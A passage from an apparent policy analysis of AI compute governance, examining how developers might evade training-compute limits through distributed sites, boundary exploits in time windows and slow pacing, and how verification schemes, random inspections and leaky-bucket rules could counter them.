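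Sharing totals could show each provider how much a customer buys elsewhere, which the customer may not want. The commitments from the first section could prevent this. Suppose a customer uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP at each of three providers and the limit is 10^24. Each provider seals its figure, the verifier combines the three seals, and the customer has to prove that the sealed sum is at most 10^24. The customer can't, because the sum is 1.2 × 10^24, even though each provider's figure is well below the limit. This works only if every provider identifies the customer in the same way and seals a zero when the customer used nothing, just as an idle chip has to sign a reading of zero.

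### The price of many small sites

A developer can also buy its own chips and spread them among sites too small for anyone to monitor. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated this strategy. In the simulation, each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require registration. The sites communicate over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. The developer has about two years, and the authorities are looking for it.

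| Threshold to pass | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute needed in one data centre for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Splitting the run wastes compute in two ways. The copies of the model diverge between synchronisations, so combining them loses some of what each has learned. In the 10^25 case, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to achieve what 10^25 would in a single data centre. Rahman already includes this loss in the cost of reaching the threshold. A small site also has little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal. The resulting model is worse than its compute would suggest, which is why the last column is below the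 threshold in two rows. Rahman thinks this quality adjustment is too harsh in mild cases, because developers often choose smaller models anyway to make them cheaper to run.

Even with these losses, reaching 10^25 costs only about three times as much as it would in one data centre. The $3.8 billion run is much worse value, since a normal data centre could match its model with about a fifth of the compute.

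The simulation also shows how little a limit on each site would achieve. In the 10^25 case, each of the 34 sites performs about 8 × 10^23 operations over the two years. If every site had an accurate counter, the statement "this site performed at most 10^24 FLOP" would be true of every site, but their combined total would be 27 times a group limit of 10^24. However, the sites are too small to need registering, so their chips may not be on any list, and no choice of boundary can fix that.

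The lower figures in the table are more reliable than the higher ones. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest threshold and a two-hundredth of the highest. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest simulated runs need far more. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data, which may not be true at 10^26 FLOP. He is confident that distributed training can pass the thresholds, but considers the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

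A government can't realistically slow down everyone's broadband to make the run more expensive. Monitoring traffic wouldn't help much, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can disguise the pattern. Rahman instead recommends a register of chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Whistleblowers are especially useful because thousands of sites need many more staff than one data centre. He expects them to work well against companies but poorly against states.

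He also proposes changing the registration limit, which counts only computing speed. A developer can therefore choose slow chips with a lot of memory and fit a larger model at each site. Fifty A100s, for example, are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory. Under his proposal, a site would also have to register if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed was below the limit. For a model of the same quality, the developer would need about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more. The main benefit is that there would be more sites to discover, since the increase in cost is modest.

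*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing. Rahman's results don't support a conclusion that broad, at least for now, because the largest runs still need thousands of sites and billions of dollars' worth of chips.

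### Random inspections

Spreading a run over more chips helps a developer stay below a limit on each chip or site, but it doesn't help the developer evade random inspections. Shavit proved the second point in 2023 for a scheme in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. An inspector later picks chips at random and looks for fingerprints from a forbidden run.

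Suppose the run needs H FLOP, each chip performs *a* FLOP per day, and the developer has C chips in total. If each chip works on the run for t days, the developer needs H/(a·t) chips. Chips save fingerprints at random times, on average f times per day, so the probability that a chip saves at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−f·t). The chance that one randomly chosen chip reveals the run is therefore

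**q(t) = H/(a·C·t) · (1 − e^(−f·t)),**

and the chance that at least one of s inspected chips does so is 1 − (1 − q(t))^s. Shavit's theorem states that a shorter t, and so a larger number of chips, never lowers this chance. The total chip time stays the same, so the chips save the same number of fingerprints on average. With more chips, fewer of those fingerprints are duplicates on the same chip, and more chips carry evidence.

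Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each save a fingerprint every ten days on average, and a run needs 3,000 chip-days. The inspector checks 100 chips.

| | 100 chips for 30 days | 1,000 chips for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per chip, at 10^15 per second | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| Within a limit of 5 × 10^20 per chip? | No | Yes |
| Chips with a fingerprint, on average | 95 | 259 |
| Chance that the inspector finds the run | 62% | 93% |

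Spreading the run over more chips brings every chip under the limit, but it also makes the run much more likely to be found. Using fewer chips for longer doesn't help the developer much either. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long.

The theorem holds only if the inspector knows about all the chips and chooses among them at random. The developer must also be unable to predict when a chip will save a fingerprint, or the developer could swap in different weights just beforehand. Finally, the rate of fingerprints per day and the total chip time must stay the same however the run is divided. An increase in chip time is not a problem for detection, because it leaves more fingerprints, and the losses in Rahman's simulation would cause such an increase. Slowing every chip down would have the same effect, so a per-chip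 speed limit that fails to cap a run could still make the run easier to find.

The scheme also needs more than a usage counter. A fingerprint shows that a chip held certain weights. The developer must then supply records of how those weights were trained, so that the inspector can tell whether the weights came from a forbidden run.

How the group is defined also affects inspections. If ten companies each lend a few chips to a shared run and the inspector visits only one company, the inspector will miss most of the evidence. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single prover and sampling from all the world's chips. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end with 90% probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. He estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic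 Energy Agency had in 2021.

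## Should the time window be fixed or sliding?

Once the parties have agreed which chips to count, they have to decide whether the time window is fixed or sliding. Suppose they allow T FLOP per window of L days. With **fixed windows**, the chips may perform at most T FLOP in each of a series of back-to-back L-day periods. With a **sliding window**, the chips may perform at most T FLOP in every L-day period, whenever it starts. The sliding rule is stricter because it also limits periods that overlap two fixed windows.

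The examples below use T = 10^24 FLOP, L = 30 days and a cluster with a top speed R of 10^18 FLOP per second. That is about 1,011 H100s. The cluster can perform 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so it reaches the limit in 11.6 days. In 30 days at full speed it would perform 2.6 × 10^24. (All calculations about this cluster are illustrations, not published results.)

The parties have to state both T and L, because many pairs of amounts and intervals give the same average rate, as *Myths about Congestion Management in High Speed Networks* points out for data traffic. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per 30 days has the same average as 3.3 × 10^22 a day or 1.2 × 10^25 a year. The daily limit would stop a cluster running at full speed after about nine hours each day, while the yearly limit would let it run at that speed for 141 days without a break.

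### Double the limit across a boundary

A developer can exploit fixed windows by putting work on both sides of a boundary. The cluster sits idle for the first 18.4 days of one 30-day window, then runs at full speed for the last 11.6 days and uses up that window's limit of 10^24 FLOP. When the next window begins, the cluster runs at full speed for another 11.6 days. It has performed 2 × 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, and the proofs for both windows are valid. The developer can't exceed twice the limit in any 30-day period, because such a period overlaps at most two windows.

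Rate limiters, which cap how often a user can call a web service, have the same problem. According to *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026), a fixed-window counter is efficient but fails when requests bunch up around the boundary between windows.

The simplest repair is to halve the fixed window's limit. *Pricing4APIs* (2023), which models how web services set prices and limits, gives the example of capping a service at four requests in any second, using either a sliding window with a limit of four or a fixed window with a limit of two. Similarly, a fixed-window limit of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would keep the cluster below 10^24 in any 30 days. But a developer that spreads its work evenly would needlessly lose half its allowance.

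The parties could also shorten the windows and reduce the limit in proportion. Any 30-day period overlaps at most 31 one-day windows, so a daily limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would keep the period's total below about 1.03 × 10^24. However, the cluster could then never use more than 39% of its capacity on any day, even if it had been idle for the previous three weeks.

A statement should spell out "every period of 30 days, whenever it starts", because some people use "sliding" for a weaker rule. *Pricing4APIs* describes a sliding window that opens with a customer's first request and closes a week later. If the next request then opens a new window, this rule has the same weakness as a fixed window. A developer could open a 30-day window with a trivial job, wait 18.4 days, use the whole allowance just before the window closes and then open another.

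### Longer periods

The same reasoning gives a limit for a period of any length D. A period of D days overlaps at most ⌈D/L⌉ + 1 fixed windows, where ⌈D/L⌉ means D/L rounded up to a whole number. With a sliding window, the developer can cut the period into ⌈D/L⌉ pieces of at most L days, each of which can contain at most T. The most that the chips can perform in D days is therefore

**(⌈D/L⌉ + 1) · T with fixed windows, and ⌈D/L⌉ · T with a sliding one.**

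The hardware sets a further ceiling of R · D in both cases.

| Period | Fixed windows | Sliding window | Cluster at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 days | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 90 days | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 365 days | 14 × 10^24 | 13 × 10^24 | 31.5 × 10^24 |

The cluster is too slow to reach the last row's limits exactly. In 365 days it can perform at most 13 × 10^24 FLOP with fixed windows and 12.4 × 10^24 with a sliding one.

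*Improved Network Calculus Delay Bounds in Time-Sensitive Networks* (Mohammadpour, Stai and Le Boudec, 2022) derives the same two formulas for data packets. Time-sensitive networks connect equipment in aircraft, cars and factories, where a late message can be dangerous. A technical standard caps the number of data frames that a device may send "during each class measurement interval", but engineers can read the interval as either fixed or sliding, so the paper needed both formulas. Under the fixed reading, a guaranteed maximum delay must allow for one extra interval's worth of traffic.

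That extra allowance is always one T, however long the period. It doubles the compute a developer can use in a month but adds less than a tenth to what it can use in a year. A sliding window is therefore most useful when the parties worry about fast runs, and does little to limit a run that stretches over many windows.

### A ban on structuring

US rules on reporting cash use fixed windows and handle the boundaries differently. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. According to eCFR's *Aggregation* (2026), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day across all its domestic branches.

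Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so each belongs to exactly one window. A compute limit needs a similar rule for a reading that spans midnight. The parties could count the whole reading in the window when it ends.

Someone could still avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday afternoon and another $9,000 on Monday night, because the second deposit would count towards Tuesday. The regulations address this with a separate rule rather than a sliding window. The rule forbids anyone to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

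This solution would work badly with a private proof. A bank sees every deposit, so it can notice two payments of $9,000 in a row and alert the authorities. A verifier that receives only proofs that usage was at most 10^24 FLOP can't distinguish two idle months from two months at 99% of the limit, so it would have no reason to suspect structuring. The record investigators would need would also stay sealed. A treaty could let inspectors open the seals if they had other evidence, such as a tip from an employee, but the ban would depend on that evidence and not on the proof.

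Open reports avoid part of this problem. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP to the US export-control agency twice a year. A customer could split a run across two half-years, but the agency could add the two totals.

Looking for suspicious patterns is also expensive. In June 2026, members of Congress asked the US Treasury's financial crimes agency to raise the reporting thresholds. In their letter, they put the annual cost of complying with the underlying law at $59 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That figure covers far more than structuring, but it suggests how much work a rule about customers' intentions can create.

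Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, for other businesses that receive cash, groups payments by transaction instead of by day. It covers instalments for a single transaction or for related ones. The equivalent for compute would be a limit on one training run.

### Moving the window in steps

A sliding window can start at any instant, but a developer can prove only a finite number of inequalities. The practical version moves the window forward in steps, for example once a day at midnight, and checks the total each time.

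This leaves a small gap. Take a 30-day period that starts at 6 a.m. The window that started at midnight, six hours earlier, contains all of it except the last six hours. That window's total is at most T, so the period's total is at most T plus six hours of work at full speed. With a step of length s, the unchecked part is always shorter than s, so no 30-day period can contain more than

**T + R · s.**

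For a daily step, this is 1.09 × 10^24 FLOP.

The true worst case exceeds the limit by only half as much. The window that starts at the next midnight also overlaps the period and leaves out only the first 18 hours. Both windows have to pass, so the excess is at most what the cluster can perform in the shorter of the two stretches they leave out. That shorter stretch is longest when the period starts at noon, because each window then leaves out 12 hours. The maximum is therefore T + R · s/2, or 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach it, the developer would run the cluster at full speed for the first and last 12 hours of the period and perform 9.57 × 10^23 FLOP in between.

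| Window moves forward every | Proofs per year | Most FLOP in any 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (fixed windows) | 12 | 2.00 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 52 | 1.30 × 10^24 |
| 1 day | 365 | 1.04 × 10^24 |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1.002 × 10^24 |

Going from monthly to daily proofs removes almost all of the excess. To remove the rest without hourly proofs, the parties can check 31-day windows against the same T. Every 30-day period fits inside one of those windows, so its total can't exceed 10^24. A developer that works at a steady pace gives up about 3% of its allowance.

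The developer can update the total each day by adding the newest reading and subtracting the one that drops out of the window, without adding up all the readings again. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's guide *How to Calculate Yearly and Rolling Totals and Rolling Averages* (2022) gives the example of a painting business that used 88 gallons of paint from March 1998 to February 1999. To move the window forward a month, the business adds the 9 gallons from March 1999 and subtracts the 7 from March 1998, which gives 90.

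The guide's numbers also show how a calendar-year limit can miss a peak. The business used 74 gallons in 1998, when it was open for only ten months, and 79 in 1999. It would have met a limit of 85 gallons per calendar year, although it used 90 gallons in the 12 months that ended in March 1999. Its busiest 12 months happened to span two calendar years, with no attempt at evasion.

The same update works on sealed numbers. Each day the verifier combines the commitments to that day's readings, about 24,000 for this cluster if every chip signs one an hour. It multiplies the old sealed total by the new day's commitment and divides by the commitment from 30 days earlier:

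**new sealed total = old sealed total × newest day ÷ day that drops out.**

The developer then proves that the new sealed total is at most T. If each proof is under a kilobyte, as in the confidential payments described earlier, even moving the window every hour would produce less than nine megabytes of proofs a year. Proof size is therefore a poor reason to prefer fixed windows, although the verifier can learn a little more about when the chips were busy from overlapping windows.

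The parties do need to fix the times of the checks in advance. Otherwise the checks can miss usage above the quota, as *Sliding-Window Quotas in Apache Hadoop YARN* (Zhao, 2026) shows for YARN, a program that shares a cluster's machines among users. YARN limits each user's average over a sliding window, but calculates the total only at moments that depend on when usage changes. In one example, a user holds 40 units of memory for 12 hours and then 20 units for 24 hours. Usage in the first 24 hours is 720 unit-hours, above the quota of 600. But YARN checks at hours 12 and 36, gets 480 both times and accepts the request.

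Zhao replayed requests from two public records of real jobs and compared YARN's decisions with an exact check. In the worst case, YARN wrongly accepted 123 of 1,200 requests and wrongly rejected 36. It could reject a small request but accept a larger one, because the larger request added another time at which YARN checked the total.

Zhao's replacement is exact because it checks the total whenever usage changes at either end of the window. Between those moments the total changes in a straight line, so it can't peak between checks. A scheduler can do this because it has the start and stop times of every job. A private proof is supposed to hide those times, so it has to check at regular intervals and accept that the total may slightly exceed the limit between checks.

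Sliding windows are also less convenient for honest developers. With fixed windows, the whole allowance returns at midnight on a known date. With a sliding window, the cluster that used its allowance in 11.6 days must wait until day 30, and then the allowance returns only as fast as the cluster used it. A planned job may fit if it starts today or next week but not in between. Zhao shows that a scheduler can quickly find all the permitted starting times for a simple job, so planning is harder but still practical.

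### Rolling limits in air permits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has dealt with time windows since the 1980s. A company has to go through a demanding review before it can build a large new source of air pollution. It can avoid the review by accepting a permit that limits, for example, its fuel use or operating hours, so that its emissions stay below a threshold, which is 250 tons a year in the EPA's examples.

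EPA's *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986) made one month the normal maximum period for a limit, even though the threshold was annual. The main reason was that annual limits would slow enforcement. The agency might have to wait a long time to establish a violation. It then had to notify the company, and could order it to comply or sue only if the violation continued for another 30 days. If a company's production varied too much for monthly limits, the EPA would accept a limit over a 365-day window that moved forward every day.

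*Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (Hunt and Seitz, 1989) turned this into firmer rules for the agency. A long window had to move forward at least once a month, and a limit per calendar year was never acceptable. For example, a permit limiting a boiler to 8,000 hours a year would fail, but one limiting it to 666 hours a month could pass.

The delay matters even more for AI. If a treaty used calendar years, the first proof would be due after 12 months, and a developer that broke the limit in February could use the resulting model until that deadline. A window that moved forward daily would expose the breach the next day, because the developer could not produce a valid proof.

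The EPA preferred short fixed windows to long sliding ones when a company could predict its needs. In *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, Rasnic (1992) treated the emergency generator as an exception, since nobody knows when it will have to run. A printer of Christmas cards, by contrast, could expect a busy season, so its permit could set a higher limit for those months and a lower one for the rest of the year. A compute treaty could do the same for a company that announces a training run in advance, but the schedule of limits would reveal when the run was due.

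A sliding window still has one boundary, the day it starts. A developer could perform 10^24 FLOP just before the agreement takes effect and another 10^24 just after. The current rule in the eCFR uses a sliding window for permits that cap a whole plant's emissions. Every month, the owner has to show that the total for the previous 12 months is below the cap. During the first 11 months, the owner adds up only the months since the permit began. This is simple but ignores everything the plant emitted before then. Rasnic recommended interim limits for the first year and mentioned that some companies had offered to include data from the year before the permit.

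If the chips already had signed counters, the agreement could include their earlier readings, but some developers would then be over the limit on the first day through no fault of their own. Zhao faced a similar problem with users whose existing reservations exceeded the exact quota, and proposed accepting any change that didn't increase an excess. For chips, this rule would allow new work only if it left every window's total at or below T. A cluster that had just performed 2 × 10^24 FLOP across a boundary would have to stay idle for 18.4 days.

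The same plant-wide rule also covers missing data. If a monitor fails, the owner has to assume that the equipment emitted as much as it could, unless the permit sets another method. This approach would suit compute limits well. When a chip fails to deliver a signed reading, the verifier can add an hour at top speed to the sealed total. One broken counter would barely change the total, but if every counter in the cluster failed for a day, the developer would lose almost 9% of its monthly allowance. The developer would gain nothing by disabling the counters during its busiest hours.

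The air rules, like the cash rules, consider intent as well as arithmetic. Hunt and Seitz describe a power company that accepts a limit of 240 hours a year on a generator designed to run almost constantly. If loan applications or reports to shareholders show that the company plans to run it for longer, the EPA treats the permit as a sham and void from the start.

### A burst allowance plus a steady rate

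A sliding window controls periods of one length tightly and longer ones only loosely. Network engineers often use a rule that limits every period at once. It comes from network calculus, a branch of mathematics that grew out of Rene Cruz's work on network delays around 1990. For every period of t days, whatever its length, the chips may perform at most

**b + r · t.**

Here b is a burst allowance in FLOP, and r is a steady rate in FLOP per day. As with the other rules, the total also can't exceed what the hardware can perform.

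Engineers call this a leaky bucket. The chips' work fills the bucket, which leaks at a steady rate r, and the developer breaks the rule if the level rises above b. Suppose b is 9 units and the leak is 1 unit a day. If the chips perform 4 units of work on the first day and 6 on the second, the level is 3 at the end of the first day and 8 at the end of the second. After a day with no work, it falls to 7. Another 4 units the next day would leave it at 10, which is over the limit.

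The rule is too weak if the parties copy its numbers from a sliding window. If the burst allowance b is 10^24 FLOP and the leak rate r is 10^24 FLOP per 30 days, the developer can use both in the same 30 days, for a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep every 30-day period at or below T, the parties must choose b and r so that b + r · L is at most T.

| Rule | Most FLOP in any 30 days | In any 60 days | In any 365 days |
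|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 10^24 per 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 12.4 × 10^24 |
| Burst of 10^24, plus 10^24 per 30 days | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 13.2 × 10^24 |
| Burst of 5 × 10^23, plus 5 × 10^23 per 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Burst of 9 × 10^23, plus 10^23 per 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

The last row shows where this rule is better than a single sliding window. The rule lets a developer run one job of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in about ten days but not repeat it the next month, and it limits the total for a year to about a sixth of what the sliding window allows. This suits a company that needs a lot of computing occasionally and little the rest of the time. A company that answers customers' questions all year would exceed the low steady rate, so it would do better with a sliding window, which lets it use its full allowance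 every month.

The parties could instead combine two windows of different lengths, as some web services do. *Pricing4APIs* describes a plan from the company FullContact that allows 300 requests in a sliding minute and 6,000 matches in a fixed month. For chips, the parties could allow 10^24 FLOP in any 30 days and 2.1 × 10^24 in any 365. These limits match the last row for a month and a year, but not for the periods in between. In 60 days, a developer could perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.1 × 10^24 under the burst rule.

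Proving the burst rule takes a little more work, because the level can't fall below zero and simple addition can't enforce that. Each day the developer seals a new level and proves three things about it:

1. It is at least yesterday's level plus today's work minus the leak.
2. It is at least zero.
3. It is at most b.

The developer could seal a level that is too high, but that would only reduce its own allowance. The three proofs are enough because when the verifier adds up the first inequality over many days, every level except the first and last cancels, so the total work is at most b + r · t.

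Daily checks also leave a smaller gap than with a sliding window. Any 30-day period lies within 31 whole days, so its total exceeds the intended limit by at most one day's leak. For the numbers in the last row, this is 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.3% of the limit, however fast the cluster is. With a sliding window, the excess depends on the cluster's top speed and reaches 4% in this example. The verifier also needs to keep only one sealed level instead of a month of sealed daily totals.

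Finally, the parties have to choose the bucket's level on the first day. If it starts empty, a developer can do one large job just before the agreement begins and another just after. If it starts full, the developer is treated as having just used its whole burst allowance, so at first it can work only at the steady rate. With the numbers in the last row, it would have to leave its chips idle for 270 days to get the full allowance.

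## Can a patient developer stay under every limit?

A limit on each time window is really a limit on average speed, so a developer can train a model of any size by running the job slowly enough. This is pacing. If the chips may perform T FLOP in every window of L days, then in D days they may perform about

**T · D / L.**

A limit of 10^24 FLOP per 30 days therefore allows 1.8 × 10^25 in 18 months. That is 18 times the training ban in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues and almost twice the EU's threshold, and the developer could hand over a valid proof for every window. (Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not published results.)

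Pacing also saves money on chips. At top speed, 390 H100s take 30 days to use up 10^24 FLOP. They would cost about $12 million at the 2025 price. A developer in a hurry would need 2,100 H100s to perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

To prevent pacing, the parties have to decide how long an evader might be willing to wait. Call this horizon H, and call the largest run they will tolerate B. A period of H days contains at most ⌈H/L⌉ times the limit under a sliding window, so the limit has to satisfy

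**T ≤ B / ⌈H/L⌉.**

With fixed windows, the denominator goes up by one. The table gives the result for sliding 30-day windows and the number of H100s that would reach each limit at top speed.

| Horizon | Limit per 30 days for B = 10^24 | H100s | Limit per 30 days for B = 10^26 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.7 × 10^22 | 30 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 3,000 |
| 2 years | 4.0 × 10^22 | 16 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1,560 |
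| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^22 | 11 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1,050 |
| 5 years | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 640 |

In the two-year row, the monthly limit for a 10^24 run is what 16 H100s can compute in a month. The draft treaty also requires registration above 16 H100s. A monthly limit low enough to stop a two-year run would therefore restrict a company of any size to the computing power of about 16 chips.

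### How long would an evader wait?

Commercial developers have a reason to keep training runs short, which is that a run that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year. If the developer buys its chips x years before the deadline and runs them until then, the compute it gets is proportional to

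**x · e^(−g·x).**

A larger x gives the chips more time but makes them older, and the best value is x = 1/g. For chip progress alone, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281, so the best run lasts about 3.6 years. Better algorithms add 0.541 to g, which shortens the run to 1.2 years. Growing budgets add another 1.03 and shorten it to 6.5 months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with all three kinds of growth in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run. The best run in that case lasts 10.2 months.

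Newer growth rates give similar answers. Rahman puts the limit at about 4.5 months. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the original formula, leaves out growing budgets and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Across 38 large language models, it also found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. If that trend continues, these runs will reach the limit around May 2027.

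But developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examined 95 training runs and found that the chips were 2.5 years out of date on average. Longer runs also got more compute per dollar, which suggests that developers could have gained by training for longer, but the longest run in the data lasted only six months. An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from more training against the disadvantage of releasing late, but still expected runs to stay under about a year.

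None of this firmly limits how long an evader might train. Under the formula, a run twice the best length gets only 26% less compute for the same money. The argument also assumes that faster rivals will overtake a slow developer. A treaty that bans large runs removes most of those rivals and, if it slows AI progress, makes long runs more attractive. Rahman estimates that under the draft treaty chips would improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and budgets by 3%, and the best run would then last 740 days.

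A long run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it, but it needs fewer chips and fewer sites. Rahman expects some evaders, including those with the most capable models, to use all the time available. Two years looks like a sensible minimum for H, and a state that faces no competition might wait longer.

### Better algorithms make the limit looser

Under a window limit, faster chips don't help a developer, because the limit counts operations however quickly or cheaply the chips perform them. Better algorithms do help. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They combined many benchmarks into a single capability score C and modelled it as

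**C = k · log F + b,**

where F is the training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same score with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute each year.

This figure is very uncertain because the three generations gave quite different values of k. The true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. That estimate is for matching a capability another model already has, which is what most evaders would be doing.

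Progress may also have sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That trend doesn't separate better algorithms from larger training runs, so it can't be converted directly into a yearly factor.

Such progress puts a paced run at a disadvantage, because a developer usually settles on its main methods at the start, so a two-year run ends with two-year-old methods. But it also lets the developer achieve more with each permitted FLOP.

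Suppose a developer wants to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's algorithms, and the limit is 10^24 FLOP per 30 days. If the developer starts now, it needs 8.2 years. It can finish sooner by waiting for algorithms to improve before it starts. The table shows the fastest plan for several rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait | Training time | Total, rounded |
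|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 years | 2.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.0 years | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.1 years | 4 months | 1.5 years |

With sixfold progress, the developer waits 18 months, trains for about seven and uses only 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, all within the limit. Fast progress lets the parties plan for a shorter run, but they also have to keep lowering B. If they leave T unchanged for a year, it allows models that would have needed six times as much compute the year before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that monitoring must cover either a growing amount of compute or a large amount from the start.

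The table assumes that the limit doesn't change the rate of progress and that this rate is the same for small and large runs. Ho and colleagues also made the second assumption, because they didn't have enough data to test it. Limits on compute could slow research down, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that they wouldn't slow it dramatically. A cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogued, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues addresses the problem more directly by also providing for a list of approved AI methods, but a usage counter can't check which methods a developer uses.

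### Checking a total and a rate together

Seferis and Fist, whose method adds up each cloud customer's suspicious jobs across providers, try to catch both fast and slow runs. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. If the rules force it to take three years or more, they consider the situation "effectively safe". Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its latest.
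2. For every interval between those two times, collect the jobs that the provider has flagged for their size, speed or bandwidth, and any that the customer has declared as training.
3. Take the jobs that run one after another, add up their operations and divide by their combined duration. Inspect the customer if the total reaches C or the rate reaches R.
4. Apply the same two tests to simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data.
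5. Apply them again to the sequential jobs and the connected simultaneous jobs together.

The total C comes from the law, for example 10^26 operations. Seferis and Fist choose R so that a frontier model would take at least three to four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, this gives

**10^26 ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second,**

which is the top speed of about 1,070 H100s.

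A customer that trains on 5,000 H100s exceeds this rate immediately. One that uses 900 never does, but its total reaches 10^26 after 3.6 years. The total can only grow as the interval gets longer, so a provider needs to check it only for the longest interval. The rate must also be checked over shorter intervals, because a customer could otherwise exceed the limit for a month and still have a low average for the year.

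The total also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. Seferis and Fist's algorithm, as written, starts from a list of jobs that are running or waiting to run. If the provider removes each job from the list when it ends, a customer can run a large job one piece at a time, and the total will never include more than one piece. The provider has to keep finished jobs on the list, ideally for at least as long as the horizon H.

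**False alarms** would be common. A cloud with a million H100s could have over 900 customers who each rent 1,070, and many would be running finished models. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think missing a dangerous run is worse than an unnecessary inspection, and few companies can afford frontier training. But the rate test also applies to companies that rent a thousand chips for an afternoon. The regulator could avoid many of these alarms by averaging the rate over at least 30 days. The test would then be a sliding window with a limit of about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, the same as in the three-year row of the first table.

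Seferis and Fist identify only one failure case, in which simultaneous jobs exchange almost no data. This could happen with a mixture of experts, a model whose parts specialise in different inputs. If a developer trained each expert in a separate job and combined them at the end with a little more training, Step 4 would leave the separate jobs out of the sum. Researchers have reported success with this approach at a much smaller scale, but nobody knows whether it would work for a frontier model. Detection would be even harder if the developer could use a hundred small jobs instead of ten larger ones.

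A plain sum over all of a customer's chips avoids this weakness because it includes every job, whether or not the jobs communicate. It would also include many more harmless jobs.

Seferis and Fist assume that three years is long enough because the evader will by then have fallen behind the state of the art. That is plausible in a race, but not under a treaty that stops everyone else. Progress in algorithms also weakens the rate limit. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with 4.6 × 10^23. The 1,070 H100s that the rate limit permits would do this in five days.

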